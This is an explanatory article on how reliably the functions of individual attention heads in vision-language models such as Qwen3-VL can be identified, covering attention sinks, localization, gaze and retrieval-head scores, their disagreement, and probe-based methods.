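# Reliability of attention-head interpretations in large multimodal models

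## What an attention head is and what an interpretation of one claims

An attention head is one of the parallel units that move information between tokens in a transformer, the neural-network design behind nearly all current language models. A transformer turns its input into a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words or patches of an image) and keeps one vector of numbers for each. A large multimodal model takes more than one kind of input and usually answers in text. The most studied kind is the vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text.

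A VLM can have a thousand heads or more, and researchers report that a few of them have recognisable functions. *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes localization heads, whose attention concentrates on the object a phrase refers to. *Gaze Heads* (Gandikota and Bau, 2026) describes heads whose attention follows whichever region the model is describing. How reliable such a finding is depends on exactly what it claims, which is often less clear than the pictures that accompany it. Nearly all the evidence comes from open-weight models of about 2 to 32 billion parameters, because the experiments need access to a model's internal vectors, which outsiders don't have for closed commercial systems.

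### From image to tokens

A VLM typically has three parts. A vision encoder, itself a neural network, turns the picture into a grid of feature vectors. A projector converts those vectors to the width the language model uses. The language model then receives image and text tokens as one sequence and processes both in the same way. In the notation of Kang and colleagues, a grid of P by P patches and a text of L tokens give a sequence of P² + L vectors.

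Much of the recent work on heads relies on Qwen3-VL, an open-weight model family from Alibaba. According to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), its projector compresses each 2 × 2 block of encoder features into a single image token. An attention map over these tokens therefore cannot be finer than one block. The model also takes features from three depths of the encoder and adds them to the image tokens' states in the first three layers of the language model. When an encoder is itself a transformer, as this one is, its own heads have already mixed information across the picture, so the token at the dog's position may carry information about the sofa beside it.

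A mask in the language model stops each token from attending to later ones. When the image comes before the question, the question therefore cannot affect how the image tokens are processed. Information from the image reaches the text tokens through their attention to the image tokens, which is why most studies examine attention at text tokens, especially the last token before the answer.

### What one head computes

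Each token has a running state, called the residual stream, and every layer adds to it. A layer contains a set of attention heads and a feed-forward network. The feed-forward network works on each token separately, so only the heads move information between tokens.

For a token with state x, a head multiplies x by three learned matrices to get a query q, a key k and a value v. The query and the keys together settle where the head attends. In the definition of Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer, the attention weight that token i gives to token j is

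$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

where d is the length of the query and key vectors. The weights are all positive and, for any one token i, sum to 1. The division by √d keeps the products from growing so large that training stalls.

The weights are only half of the computation. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, rearranged the rest of it in a helpful way. Leaving aside small constant terms, the head output at token i is

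$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, f(x_j), \qquad f(x_j) = x_j W^V W^O$$

Here W<sup>V</sup> produces the value vector and W<sup>O</sup> brings it back to the width of the residual stream. What a token contributes is thus its weight multiplied by its transformed value vector, and a large weight on a very short vector contributes next to nothing. Suppose that a head at the end of a question about a dog attends to three tokens, and that vectors have only two numbers:

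| Token | Attention weight | Transformed value vector | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch of blank wall | 0.80 | (0.1, 0) | (0.08, 0) |
| The word "the" | 0.05 | (0, 1) | (0, 0.05) |
| Patch with the dog's face | 0.15 | (3, 4) | (0.45, 0.60) |

The head's output is the sum, (0.53, 0.65). An attention map would show a bright wall and a faint dog. Yet setting the wall's vector to zero only changes the output to (0.45, 0.65), while setting the dog's vector to zero reduces it to (0.08, 0.05).

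Kobayashi and colleagues measured how much the lengths of the transformed vectors vary in BERT, an earlier text model from Google. Within a head, the lengths typically varied between 0.78 and 1.22 times the average, which would make the attention weight a tolerable first guide. In the most variable head, however, they ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. Rare words tended to have longer vectors than common ones (a rank correlation of 0.75), while the attention weights showed almost no relation to word frequency. BERT therefore discounted common words through vector length, which attention maps don't show. These results are for text and may not hold for image patches.

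In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) show what queries, keys and values each carry in a VLM, Qwen3-VL-8B. They gave the model a strip of panels, each containing a shape and a letter, and asked for the letter inside the star. They then used activation patching, copying internal vectors from a second run, with a different picture and question, into the first. When they copied the queries of eight heads at the word "star", in 81.0% of cases the model answered as if the question had named the shape from the second question. When they gave eight heads the second picture's keys, in 83.1% of cases the model looked for the star at its location in that picture. So the queries carried which shape to look for, and the keys carried where each shape was. The values carried something less obvious that affects how to read an attention map, as discussed below.

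Qwen3-VL-8B has 36 layers of 32 heads, or 1,152 heads. By convention, "L14 H24" means head 24 of layer 14. With over a thousand heads to search, some head will match almost any pattern by chance if the sample is small enough. To guard against this, Gandikota and colleagues ranked heads on 200 pairs of runs, used another 100 to choose how many heads to keep, and reported results on 500 more that they hadn't used for either choice.

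### Attention sinks

A head's attention weights must sum to 1, so a head with nothing useful to fetch must still put its weight somewhere. The weight often goes to a token whose content matters little to the answer, called an attention sink. In BERT, the separator token, which marks the end of a passage, is an attention sink. Clark and colleagues found in 2019 that it received very large weights and that changing those weights did not affect the model's predictions. They suggested that attending to the separator amounts to doing nothing.

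Kobayashi and colleagues found that, across 992 Wikipedia sequences, separators contributed little to head outputs despite their large attention weights, because their vectors tended to be shorter where the weights were larger. The rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for separators and only −0.06 for ordinary words. The wall patch in the table above behaves the same way. If a VLM head uses an image patch as a sink, a score that adds up the head's attention to the image will rank the head highly, even though it takes almost nothing from the picture. Determining whether a given bright patch is a sink requires measuring vector lengths or intervening in the model at hand.

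### Specialised heads and the dispute over explanation

When Vaswani and colleagues introduced the transformer, they looked at attention maps from their translation model and remarked that individual heads "clearly learn to perform different tasks". More systematic studies followed two years later, and *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews them. Clark and colleagues found BERT heads that linked verbs to their objects, and others that linked pronouns to the nouns they stood for. Michel and colleagues set the outputs of BERT's 144 heads to zero and found that most contributed little to the tasks they tried. Voita and colleagues let the training process decide which heads to switch off. These studies found specialised heads, but they also showed that a model could lose a majority of its heads without collapsing, so a head may have a recognisable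 speciality that the model can do without.

In the same year, Jain and Wallace (2019) concluded in *Attention is not Explanation* that attention weights mostly do not tell us which inputs mattered to a prediction. The weights agreed poorly with other measures of importance, such as how much the prediction changes when one deletes a word, although those measures agreed well with each other. Jain and Wallace also shuffled the attention weights in trained models, or searched for weights as different as possible from the originals, and still obtained nearly the same predictions. If two very different sets of weights go with the same prediction, it is hard to present either as the reason for it.

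Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the first part convincing but contested the second. Jain and Wallace had altered the weights separately for each example, without using the parameters that normally compute them, so no actual model produced the alternative maps. Such alternatives are also easy to find, because a two-class classifier reduces the 179 attention weights of an average film review to a single number, and many sets of weights give the same number.

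Wiegreffe and Pinter's own experiments gave evidence for both sides. On a news-topic task, forcing all weights to be equal lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, only from 0.964 to 0.960. The model didn't need attention for this task, so changing the weights could not prove anything. They next gave ready-made weights to a simpler model that sees each word in isolation. On film reviews, this model scored 0.905 with the weights from the trained network, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with adversarial ones. The adversarial weights also did clearly worse on two of the three other datasets. The trained weights had apparently captured something about which words matter. But they also managed to train complete models to make the same predictions with different attention, though less dramatically than Jain and Wallace had.

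The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that the answer depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation, which makes sense to a human reader, or a faithful one, which reflects what produced the output. They hold that attention may provide plausible explanations, but grant that the alternative models are a reason for caution about treating those explanations as faithful. Serrano and Smith's *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019) also raises doubts about faithfulness. In Kadem and Zheng's summary, it found that removing the inputs with the highest attention often had little effect. The dispute mostly concerned recurrent networks with a single attention layer, so its numerical results do not transfer to a VLM with 1,152 heads. The logical point that attention can look plausible without reflecting what produced the output still applies, and if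 anything is more of a concern in a model with so many parallel routes.

*Order in the Court* (2021) lists repairs that later researchers proposed, including sparser attention, guided training and corrections for vector length, but practice changed less. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (Kibria, Lafond and Arslan, 2025) reviewed research from January 2020 to January 2024 and found that attention-based techniques were still the most common way to explain multimodal models, and that the evaluation of such explanations was largely unsystematic.

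Research on language models, meanwhile, turned toward mechanisms. In the best-known result, from 2022, Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described induction heads. When text repeats itself, an induction head attends to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence and copies it forward. This description is much richer than an attention map because it covers where the head attends, what it passes on and what the model does as a result. Gandikota and Bau name induction heads among the precedents for their own work.

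### Seven claims about a head

Reports on VLM heads have inherited that richer way of speaking, and a phrase like "this head finds the object" can mean any of several things. Let H be a head, or a head set, since most studies rank heads by some score and treat the top K as a group. The claims that people tend to run together are these:

1. H shows a pattern: when the text mentions the dog, its attention lands on the dog.
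2. H's output contains certain information, such as the dog's position or breed.
3. H causes a behaviour: interfering with H changes what the model says about the dog.
4. H does one specific job, such as locating whatever object the text names.
5. The finding recurs with other prompts, images, training runs or models.
6. H explains a particular answer: the model said "terrier" here because of what H contributed.
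7. H can serve as a monitor: its activity gives warning of wrong answers while the model is in use.

The attention pattern is the easiest part to establish. Researchers record attention over many images, compare it with the known positions of objects, and check the result on images that weren't used to choose the head. But the pattern doesn't establish what the head passes on. In the panel experiment, Gandikota and colleagues found 16 "binding heads" that match the word "star" to the panel with the star. These heads pass on where the panel is, and other heads read the letter later. When the binding heads received the values of the other picture, which had different letters, the answer stayed the same in 95.4% of cases. Supporting a claim about content requires examining the output itself, either by patching or with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a label from internal activations.

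A successful probe does not show that the model uses what the probe found, because the information may be present in the head's output without any later layer using it. A causal claim needs an intervention, such as ablation (removing or suppressing the head's output), patching, or forcing the head to attend elsewhere, and the same intervention on an equal number of random heads for comparison. The binding heads pass this test. Patching the outputs of all 16 moved the answer to the predicted letter in 85.9% of cases, against at most 0.1% for random heads from the same layers. Gandikota and Bau likewise called the tracking they had observed merely correlational until they had redirected the heads and seen the descriptions change. A negative result is harder to interpret, because later components can compensate for a removed head.

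Even a large and well-controlled effect does not establish what a head does. If ablating a head ruins answers about dogs, the head may locate objects, but it may also identify breeds or support the grammar of every answer. An experiment can separate these possibilities if each predicts a different output. Gandikota and colleagues built their pairs of runs so that the model would give one letter if the patch had moved the location, a second if it had moved the request, a third if it had moved the layout of the picture, a fourth if it had copied the other run's answer, and its original letter if the patch had done nothing. This identifies the head's function on this task, but the same head could still do something unrelated on another task, which is called polysemanticity.

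All of this could hold only on strips of panels. Recurrence has two senses that are easy to confuse. The same heads may do the same job when the prompt changes, as the binding heads did when the question named a colour instead of a shape. Or a different model may have its own heads that behave similarly, which researchers can learn only by repeating the search and the intervention on that model. This second kind of recurrence does not always occur. Gandikota and Bau found comparable gaze heads in models from 2 to 32 billion parameters and in several other architectures, but not in some families whose vision encoder stays frozen during training.

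Even a finding that recurs everywhere describes average behavior. Patching the binding heads produced the predicted answer in 85.9% of cases and failed to in about one case in seven, and the average does not show which group a particular answer belongs to. To explain that answer, one has to intervene on the input that produced it and check that the answer changes as the explanation predicts.

A monitor must sort good answers from bad before anyone knows which is which. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) illustrates the difficulty with a text model that was told not to use a certain word. Where the pressure to use the word was high, the share of attention on it was 0.011 when the model disobeyed and 0.012 when it obeyed. An alarm based on that share would be useless, although the figures are averages over heads and could hide a single informative one. Testing a monitor requires counting its misses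 and false alarms, at a threshold fixed beforehand, on the kind of inputs the deployed model will receive. A causal explanation is not strictly necessary, because a head that merely correlates with errors can give good warnings while the correlation lasts. But without knowing the reason for the correlation, one has little basis for predicting when it will stop holding.

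## Finding heads by where they look

With a thousand heads available, researchers need a rule for choosing which to interpret. The most common rules use attention weights alone. The researcher runs the model on images with the relevant object or region already marked, gives each head a single score based on where it attends, and keeps the K heads with the highest scores. This needs no training, and Gandikota and Bau ran all their experiments on one graphics card. Studies differ mainly in which score they use, and that choice determines much of the result.

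The simplest score is the share of a head's attention that goes to the image as a whole. In December 2024, *Unveiling Visual Perception in Language Models*, by Bi, Guo and colleagues, described "visual heads" that concentrate on image content. The score is now mainly of historical interest, because attention to the image is a poor guide to attention to the right part of it. In *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026), Kadir and Sonntag compared the 100 heads in Qwen3-VL-8B that attend most to the image with the 100 that attend most to the region a question asks about. The two sets shared 38 to 48 heads when they measured attention to the region at the tokens of the question, and 61 to 63 when they measured it at the last token of a prompt such as "Find the truck".

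### Localization heads

Kang and colleagues kept total image attention as a first filter and added a second. They read attention at the last token of a phrase, on the reasoning that by then the model has taken in all of it. If a head gives weights a<sub>1</sub>, a<sub>2</sub> and so on to the P² image tokens, its attention sum is

$$S_{\text{img}} = \sum_{i=1}^{P^2} a_i$$

Kang and colleagues averaged each head's share of attention to the image over 1,000 random image-phrase pairs from the training set of RefCOCO, a collection of photographs with short phrases that refer to particular objects. Most heads had low averages and a few had much higher ones. They sorted the heads by average and set a threshold τ where the curve bends most sharply. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older open-weight VLM, τ was 0.24, so a head had to give about a quarter of its attention to the image on average to remain a candidate.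 They left out the first two layers, which behave differently from the rest.

The second filter measures how compact the attention is. One arranges the weights in their P × P grid and marks every patch whose weight is above the grid's mean. Marked patches that touch, even at a corner, form a connected component. If the components are C<sub>1</sub> to C<sub>N</sub>, the spatial entropy is

$$H = -\sum_{n=1}^{N} p_n \log p_n, \qquad p_n = \frac{|C_n|}{\sum_{m=1}^{N} |C_m|}$$

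where |C<sub>n</sub>| is the number of patches in a component. If all the marked patches form one blob, H is 0. Two blobs of equal size give log 2, or about 0.69, and a blob of ten patches with two stray patches elsewhere gives about 0.57. Low entropy thus means that the head attends to one compact area.

For each of the 1,000 pairs, Kang and colleagues selected the ten heads with the lowest spatial entropy from those above the threshold. A head's selection frequency is the share of pairs in which it was selected. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, L14 H24 had the highest frequency, followed by L14 H13. The heads with the highest frequencies are the localization heads.

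The procedure doesn't use the object's position, so a head that always attended to the same compact spot would pass both filters on every image. So would a head that used a single patch as an attention sink, because one patch with very high attention leaves all the others below the mean, which makes H 0. The released code guards against one such case. According to Gandikota and Bau, who adapted it, the code drops heads whose attention gathers in the bottom row of the image, a peculiarity of LLaVA. The entropy filter also penalizes a head that correctly attends to both dogs when the phrase is "the two dogs".

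To check the selection independently, Kang and colleagues turned each head's attention map into a mask and measured its overlap with the object's true outline, dividing the area the two share by their combined area. Heads that were selected more often had higher average overlap, with a rank correlation above 0.7 in every model they tried. The correlation covers only heads with a selection frequency of at least 1%, but the test is fair because the outlines played no part in the selection.

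They then used the heads to find objects. They smoothed and summed the attention maps of the top three heads, marked the bright area and drew a box around it. The table compares the scores with those of Shikra and CogVLM, which other researchers had fine-tuned for this task, and GroundVLP, the best of the earlier methods without training. All scores are for the validation sets of RefCOCO, RefCOCO+ and RefCOCOg.

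| Method | RefCOCO | RefCOCO+ | RefCOCOg |
|---|---|---|---|
| CogVLM-17B, fine-tuned | 92.8 | 88.7 | 89.8 |
| Shikra-7B, fine-tuned | 87.0 | 81.6 | 82.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, localization heads | 86.5 | 80.1 | 82.3 |
| DeepSeek-VL-1.3B, localization heads | 73.2 | 62.0 | 65.2 |
| GroundVLP, no training | 65.0 | 68.8 | 74.7 |

Three heads from a model not fine-tuned for the task did about as well as a fine-tuned model of the same size, although a larger fine-tuned model did much better. With the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the method did worse than GroundVLP on two of the three datasets. A head fixed on one spot could not have produced the LLaVA figures, so these heads do attend to the object that the phrase names. But a separate program read the attention maps and drew the boxes. Kang and colleagues did not test whether LLaVA itself relies on these heads when it answers, as Park, Choi and colleagues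 (2026) point out in *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision*.

### Gaze heads

A head that finds whatever the question asks about should attend somewhere else when the question changes. Gandikota and Bau based their score on this idea. They joined six consecutive comic panels side by side into one image and asked Qwen3-VL-8B what was happening in the first panel from the left, then the second, and so on to the sixth. The panels had no labels, so the model could identify them only by position. They recorded how much attention every head gave to each panel at the last token of each prompt.

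Each head thus gets a 6 × 6 table. If A<sub>k,j</sub> is the attention on panel j when the question is about panel k, averaged over 500 strips, the gaze score is the mean of the diagonal:

$$G = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{k=1}^{6} A_{k,k}$$

A smaller example with three regions shows how this differs from the attention sum. The numbers are the attention that two imaginary heads give to regions 1, 2 and 3. The rest of each head's attention, which totals 1, goes to text tokens.

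| Question about | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|
| Region 1 | (0.5, 0.1, 0.1) | (0.7, 0.05, 0.05) |
| Region 2 | (0.1, 0.4, 0.1) | (0.7, 0.05, 0.05) |
| Region 3 | (0.1, 0.1, 0.6) | (0.7, 0.05, 0.05) |
| Mean attention sum | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Gaze score | 0.5 | 0.27 |

Head B has the higher attention sum, but it attends to region 1 regardless of the question. Head A attends to the region the question is about, and it ranks first by gaze score. If B's attention within region 1 is compact, B could also score well on spatial entropy.

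The gaze score has a weakness too. Suppose a third head, C, gives 0.2 of its attention to the panel the question asks about and none to the other two. It follows the question perfectly, but its gaze score is only 0.2, lower than B's. Gandikota and Bau chose this deliberately, because they wanted heads that both attend substantially to the image and pick out the correct panel. Dividing each row by its total would have raised C's score to 1, but it would have done the same for a head that gave the image only a thousandth of its attention, all of it on the correct panel.

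With six panels, a gaze score above 1/6, or about 0.17, must reflect tracking. If a head's attention doesn't depend on the question, its weights are the same in every row, so its diagonal adds up to its attention sum, which cannot exceed 1, and its score is at most 1/6. In Qwen3-VL-8B, most heads score 0.05 or less, but the distribution has a tail that extends above 0.5. The heads in that tail must be tracking the question. A head further down the ranking could in principle score under 0.17 without tracking anything, and only its full 6 × 6 table would reveal this.

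Gandikota and Bau called the 100 top-scoring heads gaze heads, choosing 100 because redirecting that many steered the answers best in a later experiment. These heads are 8.7% of the total and lie mostly in layers 20 to 28.

Because the selection used a rather artificial question, they also measured the heads' attention while the model narrated a strip freely. They weighted attention by the length of the value vectors, following Kobayashi and colleagues. The attention of the 100 heads stayed on the first panel while the model described it, moved to the second within a few tokens of the narration, and continued through all six. When the prompt asked for the panels in reverse order, the attention moved from right to left. A hundred random heads showed neither pattern. On a photograph, the same heads attended to an easel, a plant and a globe as the model mentioned each. The narration results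 are better evidence that these heads follow the description, since a head could do well in the original test merely by responding to the phrase "third from the left".

### Retrieval heads and the choice of token

The scores so far read attention at the last token of the text. But a model reads a question over several tokens and usually writes its answer over several more, and a head may do its work at any of them. Park and colleagues made the choice of token explicit. Their starting point was the retrieval head, which earlier researchers had found in text models: a head that attends to the relevant passage of a long document while the model writes the answer. To look for a visual equivalent, they gave VLMs a picture and a phrase and had them write out the coordinates of a box around the object. The score for one example has the form

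$$\Theta = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{t \in Q} \Phi_{j \in K}\,[\,a_{tj}\,]$$

Here K is the set of image tokens that overlap the true box, Q is the set of text tokens whose attention is measured, and Φ turns the weights on the box into a single number. Park and colleagues considered two options for each of three choices. Q can be the prompt tokens or the answer tokens. Φ can add up the weights on the box or record only whether the most-attended token lies inside it. Results can be combined across examples by averaging the scores or by counting how often a head is selected. This gives eight scores, and most earlier methods correspond to one of them. The localization-heads method fits only partly, because it uses spatial entropy, which does not depend on the true box.

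To choose among the options, they ablated the top 20 heads under each score by setting their outputs to zero, then measured how often the model still drew a correct box. The lower the accuracy, the more important the heads. They settled on answer tokens, summed weights and averaging, and called the resulting top 20 heads visual retrieval heads. Each of the last three columns below differs in one of those choices.

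| Model | No ablation | Chosen score | Prompt tokens | Most-attended token | Frequency count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.1 | 7.5 | 7.7 | 8.1 | 8.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 91.3 | 20.4 | 51.1 | 33.6 | 22.0 |
| InternVL3-8B | 93.6 | 8.8 | 15.8 | 7.9 | 9.9 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 90.5 | 32.0 | 45.7 | 64.0 | 37.6 |

All four scores find heads that matter for this task, since ablating 20 random heads lowered accuracy by less than two points in every model. Park and colleagues conclude that the choice of tokens matters a great deal and the other two choices little. Their claim about tokens holds for Qwen3-VL-8B but hardly for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Their claim about the other choices fails for InternVL3.5-8B, where replacing the sum with the most-attended token weakened the score more than changing the tokens did. The ranking of the scores also depends on how many heads one ablates. With five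 heads in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the prompt-token score found more important heads (accuracy fell to 56.1, against 79.3 for the chosen score), and it was also slightly ahead with 50 heads in Qwen3-VL-8B. The chosen score is a good default for selecting about 20 heads in a model that writes boxes.

The advantage of answer tokens may not extend much beyond that task. Kadir and Sonntag selected heads with prompts like "Find the truck" and tested them on multiple-choice questions that asked for a single letter. In that test, the model depended more on the heads found at the question tokens than on those found at the answer tokens. A plausible reason is that the model must keep attending to the image while it writes a string of coordinates, but has done most of the searching before it answers with a single letter.

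Park and colleagues also recovered nearly the same top 20 heads with five to ten annotated images as with 200. They treat any score above 0.005 as high, and at most 4% of heads reach that level. By the formula, such a head can give the object as little as half a percent of its attention, averaged over the tokens of the answer. Many of those tokens are brackets and commas, where there may be nothing to look up.

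Sun, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Insights into Functional Sparsity in Multimodal LLMs via CoRe Heads*, use the prompt-token score. They add up a head's attention to the relevant region and average over the question's tokens, as in the fourth column of the table. They call this score retrieval attention mass and the highest-ranking heads, the top 5% in their main analyses, context-aware retrieval heads, or CoRe heads. The range of regions is new. The region is a box around an object in photographs, a box that moves over a stretch of time in videos, and the page or figure that contains the evidence in long documents. In Qwen3-VL-4B, about 30 heads were in the top 5% on all four of their datasets.

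Sun and colleagues argue that counting only attention inside the marked region separates true retrieval heads from attention sinks. This holds for a sink in a corner of the picture, but less clearly for a head that always attends to the middle, because that head scores well whenever the object is there. The gaze test limits this problem because it includes a question about every panel of the same strip. One could do the same with photographs by naming several objects in each and comparing the attention maps.

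Another variant ignores the amount of attention. For prompts with several images, *Heads That Write, Not Just Point* (2026) defines pointer heads as those that most often give the correct image more attention than any other image. By this standard, heads A and C in the earlier example would be perfect, and head B would be right one time in three. Head C is therefore excellent or poor depending on whether the score includes how much a head attends to the image.

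### How far the selected sets agree

If these scores all measure the same property, they should pick out mostly the same heads. Gandikota and Bau compared three of them on Qwen3-VL-8B: their own, the localization-head method, and the score that MaskCD (Deng and Yang, 2025) uses to find Image Heads, which are heads whose total attention to the image is unusually high for their layer. The last column shows how many heads random sets of 100 would share on average.

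| Sets | Shared in top 10 | Shared in top 100 | Expected by chance in top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze and Image Heads | 0 | 43 | 8.7 |
| Gaze and localization heads | 1 | 26 | 8.7 |
| Image Heads and localization heads | 0 | 33 | 8.7 |
| All three | 0 | 13 | 0.75 |

The top-10 sets are nearly disjoint, so the methods disagree most about the heads that each ranks highest. The three top-100 sets have only 13 heads in common, but this is more than chance would predict. Three independent random draws of 100 heads from 1,152 would share less than one head on average.

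Even this may overstate the agreement. Heads with strong attention to the image tend to cluster in certain layers, and gaze heads lie mostly in layers 20 to 28, which contain 288 heads. If each method drew 100 heads at random from those layers, any two sets would share about 35 heads and all three would share about 12, which is close to the observed overlap. This is only an illustration, since the other two sets may not lie in exactly those layers, but it shows that methods can overlap well above chance even if they agree on little more than the layers.

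The figure of 26 shared heads may also understate the agreement. To find the localization heads, Gandikota and Bau averaged each head's attention map over all six questions and all 500 strips, then ranked the heads by the spatial entropy of the average, instead of computing selection frequencies. Averaging can make a head look diffuse when its attention moves between regions. In the three-region example, A's attention moves and its average is a diffuse (0.23, 0.20, 0.27), whereas B's attention stays in place and its average is still (0.7, 0.05, 0.05). The adapted method could therefore reject heads that the gaze score selects and that Kang and colleagues' original procedure, which examines one map at a time, might have kept.

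Kadir and Sonntag avoided the problem by using one formula throughout, the average attention from chosen tokens to the correct region, and changing one ingredient at a time. They worked with Qwen3-VL-8B and six-panel strips, made either of comic panels or of photographs. The question was either of the gaze type ("What is happening in the third panel from the left?") or of the retrieval type ("Find the truck"). They read attention at the last token of the prompt, at the tokens of the question or at the tokens of the answer. For each combination they selected the top 100 heads, with these results:

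| What changes | Heads shared, of 100 (median or range) |
|---|---|
| Nothing (two random halves of the same data) | 96–99 |
| Comics or photographs | 84 |
| Type of question | 55 |
| Tokens at which one reads attention | 49 |

A given score selects almost the same heads each time (first row), so chance is not the main source of disagreement. Park and colleagues also found this stability with their five to ten examples. The kind of picture also matters little. But rephrasing the question or reading the attention at another token changes half the set. The top 20 heads change as well. With gaze-type questions about photographs, reading attention at the last token gave 19 of the 20 leading gaze heads. Reading it at the question tokens gave only 7 of them, but it gave 14 of the 20 leading heads from the retrieval score that uses answer tokens.

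Some of this disagreement may arise because heads act at different tokens. In the panel experiments of Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues, some heads acted at the word "star", and a score that reads only the last token of the prompt cannot detect what they did there. Two sets with few heads in common may therefore carry out successive steps of the same task. The type of question also matters, because finding the third panel requires the model to count positions, while finding a truck requires it to recognise a truck, and a head could be good at counting but useless for recognition.

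The phrase "the heads that do grounding" is therefore best avoided, where grounding means linking words to the part of the image they refer to. On Qwen3-VL-8B, the three top-100 sets in Gandikota and Bau's comparison contain 211 different heads, or 18% of the model, and 135 of these are in only one set. The model has 13 grounding heads if all three methods must agree, or 211 if any one of them is enough. The studies also differ in how many heads they select, using 3, 20, 100 or the top 5%. Kadir and Sonntag recommend that anyone who reports such heads state the question, tokens and images used to select them, and readers also need the cut-off. "The 100 heads of Qwen3-VL-8B with the highest gaze scores on comic strips" is a clumsy description, but it is limited to what the selection has established.

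The 13 heads in all three sets attend strongly to the image for their layer, have compact average attention, and have high gaze scores. But the agreement between the three methods is not independent confirmation of a function, because all three use the same attention weights. The weights also do not show how much a head passes on.

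## Finding heads by what their outputs contain

A head's output is harder to read than its attention map. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the main model in this section, the output is a vector of 3,584 numbers, and nobody can tell by looking at them whether they represent "three" or "terrier". Researchers interpret these vectors by training a probe to recognise a chosen kind of content, projecting them onto the model's vocabulary to see which words score highest, or breaking many of them down into a few directions with known meanings. A probe can find any content the researcher has labels for. Projection and decomposition need no labelled examples, but they find only content that resembles words.

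### Training a probe on each head

Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Functional Roles of Attention Heads in Vision Language Models*, used probes to look for heads that specialise in particular steps of reasoning. They first built a dataset, CogVision, by taking 2,000 questions about images from existing test collections and having OpenAI's GPT-4.1 split each one into a chain of subquestions. Each subquestion should need only one of eight functions. Three functions are mainly visual: low-level visual reception (colour, shape, position), high-level visual reception (objects and scenes) and visual knowledge recall. The other five are extracting information from text, recalling facts, mathematical reasoning, inference and decision-making.

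One question, for example, shows a table of patients and asks for an odds ratio. Its four subquestions ask, in order, for the numbers in the table (high-level visual reception), the formula (recalling facts), the result (mathematical reasoning) and the matching option (decision-making). Three annotators discarded incoherent chains and corrected the function labels. A second OpenAI model disagreed with about 39% of GPT-4.1's answers, and a human annotator settled those cases. This left 1,409 questions with 5,744 subquestions.

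The VLM then answered each subquestion, with the earlier steps of the chain as context. A separate language model picked out the most informative tokens of the answer, and Jiang and colleagues averaged each head's output over those tokens. If x is this average, the probe computes

$$p = \sigma(\theta \cdot x)$$

where θ is a list of learned weights and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. A value above 0.5 means that the probe assigns the answer to the function. The positive examples are correct answers to subquestions with that function, and the negative examples are equally many correct answers to other subquestions, so guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5.

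Each head gets one probe for each of the eight functions. Qwen2.5-VL-7B has 784 heads (28 layers of 28), so it needs 6,272 probes. On the test questions, fewer than 7% of the heads reached an accuracy above 0.9 across the eight functions. The share was about 2% each for high-level visual reception and mathematical reasoning, and under 1% for each of the others. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the model relies on small, specialised groups of heads.

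The probes may, however, be detecting something other than the labelled functions. They read the tokens of the answer, and answers to different kinds of subquestion look different. Arithmetic tends to end in a number, and decision-making in an option such as "B", so a probe for mathematical reasoning could do well by detecting digits. Jiang and colleagues compared the wording and length of the subquestions and found no systematic differences between functions, but this check doesn't cover the answers or a subquestion's place in the chain. Decision-making usually comes last, so a probe could identify it from the long context. When the researchers changed how much of the main question and the earlier steps the prompt contained, the map of accurate heads changed noticeably. They take this as a reason to include the context, but the map would also change if the probes were partly detecting the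 context itself.

### The layer average and the number of probes

The head's own output was not the only input to its probe. Earlier work had suggested that functions depend on depth, so Jiang and colleagues joined to each head's vector the average output of all M heads in its layer:

$$x'_h = [\,x_h\,;\,\bar{x}\,], \qquad \bar{x} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} x_m$$

A probe can use only the second half of this input, the average, which is the same for every head in the layer. If the function can be decoded from the average, all 28 heads can score well, including those whose own output contains nothing relevant. A whole-layer baseline, a probe trained on the average alone, would correct for this, because each head would be credited only with its improvement over that baseline. If the baseline scores 0.88, a head's score of 0.89 is almost no evidence that its own output contains relevant information,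 while 0.95 is some evidence. Jiang and colleagues do not report such a baseline.

Their appendix tests the layer average differently, on Qwen2.5-VL-3B. They selected heads with and without the average, suppressed the selected heads, and measured how well the model still answered. The table gives the accuracy on mathematical subquestions.

| Input to the probes | Selected heads suppressed | Random heads suppressed |
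|---|---|---|
| Head output alone | 85.37 | 92.68 |
| Head output and layer average | 2.43 | 87.80 |

Adding the average clearly leads to a set of heads that the model cannot do without, but this doesn't show that each head in the set carries the function. If the average dominates the scores, the top-ranked heads will mostly make up a few nearly complete layers, and suppressing those may do great damage whatever the individual heads do. Random heads from the same layers would be the right comparison, but Jiang and colleagues describe their random heads only as equal in number. The first row is rather discouraging for the idea that single outputs identify the heads for arithmetic, since suppressing the heads chosen on their own outputs lowered performance by only seven points more than suppressing random ones.

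With thousands of probes, some will also score well by luck, especially when there are few test examples, as there can be. CogVision's test set has 111 decision-making subquestions, and in one of the published runs Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 41 of them correctly. Only correct answers count as positives, so with an equal number of negatives the probe's test set would have about 82 examples. The accuracy of a probe that guessed would have a standard deviation of 5.5 percentage points. The best of 784 such probes would score about 0.67, so luck alone doesn't produce scores above 0.9.

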